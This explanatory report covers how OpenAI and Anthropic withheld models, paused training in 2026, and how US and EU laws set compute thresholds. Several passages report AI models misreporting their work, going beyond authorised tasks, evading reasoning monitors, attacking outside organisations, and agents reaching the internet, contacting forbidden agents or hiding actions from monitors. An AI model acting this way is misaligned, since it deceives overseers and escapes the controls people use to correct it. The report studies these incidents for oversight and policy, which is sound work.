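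OpenAI was holding back a stronger model in the same months. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on the same day as Claude. In between, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used their findings in further training. It reported that the released version was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. This work changed how GPT-4 behaved, but not its size or most of what it had learned.

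Before OpenAI released GPT-4, its staff were already using the model for programming, customer support and content moderation, and to help people judge the output of other models. Some of the public was using it too, through a chatbot that Microsoft opened in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft confirmed five weeks later that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. In its first days the chatbot threatened one user and told another that it loved them, so OpenAI's months of careful testing had not covered every product through which the public could use the model.

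No rival released anything comparable during those seven months, and OpenAI had ChatGPT to sell from November, so the delay carried little commercial risk. Any company would also have needed some months to turn a raw model into a product. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that state-backed hackers had misused their models for tasks such as translation, debugging and drafting phishing messages, which were far less serious than the worst harms people had feared.

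A later delay at Anthropic lasted just under a week. In February 2025, its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), he postponed the launch for more tests, although rivals were preparing releases and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. The testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay had no obvious commercial motive, though waiting a week costs a company little money.

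### Restricting who can use hacking skills

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had approved, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Such a restriction can give defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have anything as good. This advantage lasts only until another developer releases an equivalent model or somebody steals the weights.

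Amodei wrote afterwards that Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". By September, five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had a model that it classed as Critical for cybersecurity. The two companies use different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that defenders had months rather than years to prepare. Anthropic kept developing the same line of models and released Claude Fable 5 in June. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions later updates to both Mythos and Fable.

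OpenAI sold access to GPT-6 Astra but restricted some of its functions. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model with customers of its Daybreak programme and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. According to Standart, the public version refuses tasks such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw. OpenAI planned to let vetted security specialists do more of this work through Daybreak, including checking vulnerabilities and analysing malware.

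OpenAI warned that its extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence, according to Outlook Business' *GPT-6 Astra Explained*. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI says it also began monitoring all external use in which Astra operates tools, at "significant compute cost", with a system that parallels the one it runs internally. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that OpenAI called this decline serious. Restricting customers cannot solve this problem, and OpenAI released the model despite it.

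It is too soon to say whether either restriction prevented attacks. Attackers seldom disclose their tools, and a flaw that a defender fixes in time leaves no incident to count. The companies may also have had a commercial motive, since large customers with security teams pay well and early access can win their loyalty. That motive doesn't explain why OpenAI blocked functions it could have sold more widely.

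### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, less than two months after its predecessor, but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe.

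Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to it. If training rewards a model for finishing a task, the model can earn the reward by working around an obstacle, but may not earn it by stopping to ask permission. A developer has to teach the model to distinguish obstacles that are merely inconvenient from limits that somebody set on purpose.

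Mint reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that had reached the internet from a supposedly offline training run on 20 September. OpenAI still released another 6.1 model, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference the day after the announcement, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. ITPro reported that OpenAI would not say whether it planned to keep testing 6.1 Astra internally.

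On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after shelving 6.1. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than 6.1. OpenAI does not appear to have explained how 6.2 relates to 6.1, and no public evidence settles whether it gave the same pretrained model different post-training or started from another pretrained model. Seven weeks is very little time to pretrain, post-train and test a frontier model, so OpenAI most likely reused the 6.1 base or had another one well under way before September.

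It is also unclear how far OpenAI fixed the faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi (thezvi), quotes the system card, the safety report published with the model, which says GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had rejected 6.1 Astra partly for how it reported its work, so the omissions suggest that this fault may not be fully fixed. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than 6.1 Astra in this respect, but without published scores for 6.1, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI repaired the model or accepted a milder version of the same fault.

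OpenAI became stricter about access. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says that at launch, the version that refuses fewer hacking requests would go only to a smaller group, which OpenAI approves separately under the name Daybreak Red. The card also has a chapter on the models' use inside the company, and Zvi notes that staff had been using them with controls similar to those for customers.

OpenAI lost ground to competitors because of the delay. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis while charging less, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). At release, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index, ahead of Carbon's 60 but behind Fable's 65. The hold also served OpenAI's commercial interest as well as safety, because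 businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

### Anthropic's hold on new frontier models

On 30 November 2026 several outlets reported that Anthropic had stopped releasing its newest models to the general public. The reports are correct, but they rely on Anthropic's own account, an essay Amodei published that day in which he also postponed the pretraining of the company's next model. A Reuters report carried in The Standard, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, describes a pause in the general release of new frontier models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covers only some of them. Models already on sale are not affected.

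Anthropic is holding back release until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. It has given no end date and no test for when its safeguards are good enough, so it can lift the hold whenever it likes, and outsiders can't say whether it did so too early or too late.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. None of the earlier holds is known to have included such a limit, which affects development more directly than any limit on customers' access. METR found that, in October, unreleased models were already speeding up Anthropic's research. If Anthropic withholds such models from the public but lets its researchers use them freely, the gap between the models it has and those everyone else can see will widen.

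Amodei called these postponements "costly delays", Scripps News reports. The cost is hard to verify. Fable 5.2 already led the Artificial Analysis index, so Anthropic needed a new product less than its rivals. It had also gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading isn't enough to judge what investors thought of the hold, but they were evidently not alarmed. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

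### The charge that withholding is publicity

Critics have called withholding models a publicity stunt since GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, and called the refusal to release it the "opposite of open". A company that describes its model as too dangerous for the public is also advertising how powerful it is, and people without access cannot check the claim. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2 to journalists while most researchers had to wait. It created its for-profit arm a month later, and Microsoft had invested by July. These events don't prove that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity, but the attention was useful to the company.

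The suspicion now extends to what companies ask of governments. Freedom Bunker quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who called Amodei's November plan "Skynet with a press office". He objected mainly that the plan depends on the regulator, and that Amodei had not explained how to control the officials who could shut AI systems down. But he also argued that the leading companies would write the rules and shut out smaller ones, in which case the warnings help the companies that issue them.

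The first Claude is the best evidence against the charge that developers hold models back for publicity. Anthropic did not announce in 2022 that it had a model too dangerous to release, so it got no publicity from the decision when it mattered, and it lost the chance to be first. GPT-6.1 Astra also fits the charge poorly. OpenAI told customers that its new model was more deceptive than the old one, days after admitting that an agent had escaped its controls, and two competitors then passed OpenAI.

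The danger has also become easier to demonstrate. In 2019 OpenAI could point only to what a text generator might one day do. By September 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The accusation that developers hold models back for publicity is therefore somewhat plausible for GPT-2 and much less so for the restrictions of 2026, though a company can sincerely fear its model and also enjoy the attention.

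### What the holds changed

| Model | Length of hold | Comparable rival release meanwhile | What the hold changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nearly nine months | Yes, from August 2019 | Date |
| First Claude | At least six months | ChatGPT | Date |
| GPT-4 | Seven months | None | Date, and the model's own behaviour |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | Little time for one | Date |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved organisations only | OpenAI's Astra, after five months | Audience |
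| GPT-6 Astra | About four weeks from the warning; some functions still restricted | Claude Fable 5.1, in general ability | Date and audience |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon | Date, and perhaps the next model |
| Anthropic's newest models | Open-ended | Too early to tell | Date so far, and internal use of one model |

In six of the eight cases, the hold changed when the model was released or who could use it, but had no visible effect on the next model. GPT-4 behaved better when it was released, but the developers of all six went on to build more capable successors. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in which the hold may have changed the next model, if OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 differently because of what it had found. Even then, the hold would have changed the model's conduct and not its scale, and OpenAI was selling a more capable product within seven weeks.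 Anthropic's hold could become a second exception if it keeps the company's own researchers from using the new models for long.

These are only the cases that became public. A developer would have no obligation to disclose that it had dropped a model, or left a skill out of the next one after a bad test, so the count may miss the decisions that changed development most.

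## The training pauses of 2026

A developer that withholds a finished model can still train the next one. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted or postponed training, citing safety and security. The pauses lasted from 11 days to at least six weeks, and each covered only part of the company's work.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when its agents attacked outside systems during a test. As the company explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This kind of access had made the attack possible. The halt applied to inference, but it also affected reinforcement learning, because many training tasks involve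 running code. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research systems, have testers attack them and extend its monitoring. Neither of OpenAI's two main accounts gives dates, but the pause must have fallen between the discovery of the break-in and 18 August, when OpenAI was already describing this part of the slowdown as finished.

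OpenAI wrote in a separate post that the pause "did not halt all research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as did work on products for customers. OpenAI described a pause in reinforcement learning, and its accounts don't suggest that it stopped pretraining.

On 7 August OpenAI added stricter conditions because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It required all work with Astra, and all other cyber-related work, to run under its tightest security, and paused work that did not yet qualify. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skills. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads were still waiting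 to move to the new systems, with safety and alignment work given priority. Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment research at OpenAI, said, "We are very far from everything running back to normal", as quoted by Forkast.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, longer than the rest. It first wanted evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved well and the safeguards worked. It restarted the run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold lasted 38 days if OpenAI stopped the large run on 21 July, when it disclosed the break-in, or three weeks if it stopped the run only after the warning about Astra. It isn't clear how far the run had got, since OpenAI called it "planned" in August and "restarted" in September. The difference matters less than it might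 seem, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training later.

OpenAI published some of its alignment evidence four days after the restart. It had added off-limits targets to the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the break-in, to see whether a model would attack those targets instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra make unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had focused Astra's alignment work on respect for security restrictions, so good results on its own tests of this may not carry over to other situations. The tests also did not cover Astra's successors, which the large run was meant to produce.

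The duty to halt in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework never had to stop a run by itself, because OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level only on 1 September and, in the same post, judged the safeguards good enough for release. The policy probably explains why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly after 7 August, as a precaution in case the model turned out to be Critical. The two-week pause looks more like an attempt to fix what had gone wrong. Almost any company whose systems had broken into another company's would have stopped to find out how, whatever its safety policy required.

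OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which may set it back by more than the two-week pause did. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. At the frontier's trend of fivefold growth a year, training compute takes about six weeks to grow by 20 per cent. If the overhead applied to a whole training run, OpenAI would therefore stay about six weeks behind where it would have been without the monitoring. The actual delay is smaller, because only part of a run's compute goes into inference that OpenAI monitors this way.

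### The second pause at OpenAI

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, an internal research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The improved monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the expected automatic stop did not happen, which confused staff, and that the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that its teams should pause any activity they could not clear within 30 minutes.

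OpenAI then paused much more than it had in the summer. The Press Trust of India quoted it as saying it had stopped all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Customers kept access to models already on sale, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, during the pause.

Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. OpenAI publicly disclosed this 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

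To decide whether it could resume training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents succeeded several times. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, reached the live internet, and found ways to communicate with agents they should have had no contact with. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It concluded that agents could not easily reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

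That conclusion allows that the models may still be able to get out by routes that take effort to find, or by routes on which OpenAI expects to catch them. The tests were fairly demanding, since OpenAI used its strongest models and, according to Exame, gave them code and hints. However, finding that many flaws shortly before a restart suggests that others remain, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find gaps.

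OpenAI itself decided to resume training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported on a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

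On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this an aspiration. If it became a requirement, developers would have to justify continuing a run, whereas in the summer OpenAI had needed a reason to stop one. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was training frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead.

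### Anthropic's two interruptions

Anthropic had also paused part of its training in the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during tests, break-ins that its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

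An environment here is a simulated setting with tasks for the model and a way to score its performance. A frontier model trains in many of them. Pausing the risky ones holds back particular skills, such as working with networks or security tools, while training in the others can continue. Such a pause might not delay the next model.

The larger interruption came in November, when Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training the new generation. It wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the delay.

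That makes the delay a clearer case of restraint than either of OpenAI's pauses, which followed a failure that had to be fixed. It is also harder to check, because the public had not heard of a planned November start until Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November. A company could have other reasons to start late, such as a shortage of chips or an unfinished design. Amodei writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, and they could confirm the original schedule.

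Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. As with OpenAI's pauses, the developer decides whether it has met its own condition.

As part of its preparations, Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help, and improving its training environments and pretraining data. Before adopting major new training methods, it is also checking that they are safe and leave a model's behaviour easy to monitor. This check could affect what Anthropic builds as well as when. If the company rejected a method that made a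 model more capable but harder to monitor, it would give up capability for safety in a way that a few weeks' delay does not.

Anthropic has also moved staff. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. More than 100 others are now following, including some senior team leaders. The signature count on July's open letter implies that Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees, so the second group is about 2 per cent of the company. It is a larger share of the people who know how to train a frontier model, and their absence will probably hinder capability work for as long as it lasts.

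| Pause | Trigger | Work stopped | Work that continued | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Smaller runs, evaluations, other research, products | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI, largest run | The break-in and the warning about Astra | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs under stricter controls | About three to five and a half weeks, to 28 August |
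| Anthropic, summer | Followed break-ins during its own tests | Higher-risk training environments, external cyber evaluations | Other environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Products, the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, higher standards | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller research projects, products | At least six weeks, to January or later |

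### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced an experimental rule for newly trained models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that when a new model "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers can examine the model during that time. The rule applies to internal use, which limits on release do not cover. Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he wants the law to start with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

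The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers still have the previous model. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, researchers using the old one during the wait do 14 days' worth of work at the old pace instead of 16.8. With the new model, they make up the missing 2.8 in about 2.3 days, which is the actual delay. The delay is longer when the new model is much better than the old one, which is also when its developer has the most reason to examine it before using it.

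When METR examined Anthropic in the autumn, the company had been finishing an unreleased model every month or two. At that rate, its newest model would be off limits for capability research between a quarter and half of the time. The exact share depends largely on which models Anthropic decides "advance the frontier" and on when it considers training finished, since researchers can use an early version of a model before the final one is ready.

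### How much capability the delays cost

METR's latest estimate has the time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Take a rounder figure of four months, or 122 days, for how fast capability doubles. A developer that makes no progress at all for *d* days then falls behind its own trend by a factor of

2^(d/122)

| Case | Days lost | Share of a doubling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 | 0.09 | 1.06 |
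| OpenAI's summer pause, or Anthropic's wait | 14 | 0.11 | 1.08 |
| OpenAI's largest run, at most | 38 | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| Anthropic's delay, at least | 42 | 0.34 | 1.27 |

Anthropic's six-week pause reduces a model's time horizon on a given date by a factor of 1.27, for example from 50 hours to about 39. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress at the current pace is 1.6 points, well within the uncertainty around a single model's score.

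All of these factors are upper estimates, because no company stopped making progress altogether. Researchers who can't start a large run can still use small ones to look for better methods that will improve the large run when it begins. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models through post-training, and the chips it had set aside for pretraining are free for other work. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their normal progress comes from this work, but if it supplies half, Anthropic loses the equivalent of 21 days, and its factor falls from 1.27 to 1.13.

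The loss could also grow over time. If each new model speeds up the research behind the next, a model that arrives six weeks late starts speeding up that research six weeks late, and so does its successor. The developer may never catch up to where it would have been without the delay. The effect would have to be strong to outweigh everything that continues during a delay, but it gets stronger as AI does more of the research.

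### What rivals released in the meantime

Other developers kept releasing models throughout. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported, and Google announced its first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the month Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining.

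Developers usually finish training a model weeks or months before they release it, so these launches are poor evidence of what anyone was training during the pauses. They do show that OpenAI's competitors kept releasing products during that time. Google, Meta and xAI are not publicly known to have paused training in these months, although Google and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their models.

The 11 days may have helped Anthropic and Google get ahead of OpenAI for a while in the autumn, but OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably mattered more. OpenAI released a stronger model 75 days after launching GPT-6 Astra. The next day, it wrote that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". That may well be true, but OpenAI was still releasing flagship models less than three months apart.

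The capability trends show no slowdown either. METR's estimate of 3.6 months, published after both of OpenAI's pauses, is faster than the long-run rate up to 2025, though a two-week interruption would have been too short to show up. Anthropic's delay can't have affected any published score yet, because the model it postponed would still have been in training.

### Whether the delays are long enough to matter

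Both companies say the delays were significant. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Altman told TIME in August that getting safety right was more important than any company's momentum. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers lost no time, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over them.

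Neither company has put a figure on the cost, but the reasoning is plausible. Companies overtake one another every few months, so six weeks can decide who has the best model when a large customer signs a contract. The same six weeks may do very little for safety, because a delay reduces risk only if it lasts long enough for somebody to solve a problem.

The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that the pauses "are not going to end up meaning very much" if developers can train a new generation in about a week. It describes a swarm of 10,000 agents running on a model that had been in training for only a few days, and points out that nobody could have known whether such a model was aligned. If training is that fast, a two-week pause still delays the next model by two weeks, but the developer can then produce several generations before outsiders finish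 studying the first. A fixed halt would then do less for safety than a rule that applies to every new model.

A six-week delay looks short by Amodei's own standard. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one year, and its rivals would have to slow down too, or they would reach those levels first.

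He better explains what the time is for. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so developers could learn little from them about those dangers. He thinks they can learn more now. The security work of 2026 partly supports his view, since OpenAI found and closed ways out of its systems within 11 days and Anthropic fixed thousands of flaws. But these were mostly engineering problems, which a company can solve in weeks with enough people. No one has shown that six weeks is enough to make a model reliably well-behaved, and OpenAI's second incident came soon after a pause that it had used partly to strengthen alignment.

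The companies do not claim to have done enough. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures first steps that he hopes to formalise, and in September he had already written that pacing "does not mean halting model training". On this view the first delays can be short because their purpose is to find out whether a company can slow down, what it loses by doing so, and whether others will follow. Before 2026 nobody had much evidence on these questions. OpenAI has since shown that it can stop its most advanced training within days and start it again, which should make it harder for developers to claim that a pause is impractical.

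If the 14-day wait is an experiment, it needs results that outsiders can judge. Anthropic could publish how often it found a problem during the wait that its earlier tests had missed, and how much not having the new model slowed its research. Without such figures, a regulator would have little evidence for choosing between 14 days and 90.

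## Compute thresholds in law

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to end their training pauses. A law can take such decisions away from a company. Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have written several laws that single out the largest models, mostly by training compute, but none of these laws caps compute.

### American laws and the 10^26 line

President Biden set the first threshold in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations. A company developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights, and the results of its red-team tests.

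The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training reaches perhaps 40 per cent of full speed, so a training run of that size would take about a month.

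The order set no fines of its own and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first model clearly above the order's main threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. However, the duty to report applied from the time a company planned the training.

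California's SB 1047 would have gone furthest. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down completely before training began. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. If a violation caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation.

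Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts toward it both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, including models withheld from the public. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15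 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach and does not cap compute either. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that both states were considering bills with published safety protocols and annual outside audits.

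| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Report training, security and test results | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | 10^26 and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
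| SB 53, California | 10^26, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

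Caps that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute exist only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include such a cap. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the lowest cap and half the highest. The caps differ so widely partly because some of the proposals would stop development well below today's frontier, while others would allow models larger than any now known.

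### What counts towards the European total

The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds. The first comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which normally treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models must document them and respect copyright.

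The second threshold is in the Act itself. Above 10^25 FLOP, it presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society. This threshold applies to cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. A developer has to add up:

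- pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- the generation of training data that is not public, including whatever the developer discards (if it generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100)
- the training of any other model whose weights it merges into the new one

A developer can leave safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models out of its compute count. It can also leave out the compute that went into a stronger model whose outputs it uses to teach the new one.

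Developers can estimate the total from the size of the model and its training data, or from their hardware. For the hardware method, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved and the running time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent for 60 days, perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

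The European Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of pretraining as work on the same model, so post-training adds to the model's total training compute. A different company that modifies the model becomes its provider (the Act's word for the company responsible) only in exceptional cases. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for the modification's compute at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

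A model below 10^25 FLOP can still come under the stricter rules, because the Commission may designate it on other grounds. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold but ten times the Biden order's threshold for biological models.

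### How a model crosses the EU line

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer knows this before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. In the notification, it gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. It does not need the Commission's permission to begin training.

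When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model should be exempt. It has to provide evidence, such as forecast benchmark results, that the model will not match the most advanced models of the time. The Commission has said that this standard will rise as models improve, and that it will consider how far above the threshold a model is. By late 2026 our developer would have a reasonable case, since Grok 4 used about 28 times as much compute. It could not argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. The duties continue while the Commission considers the request.

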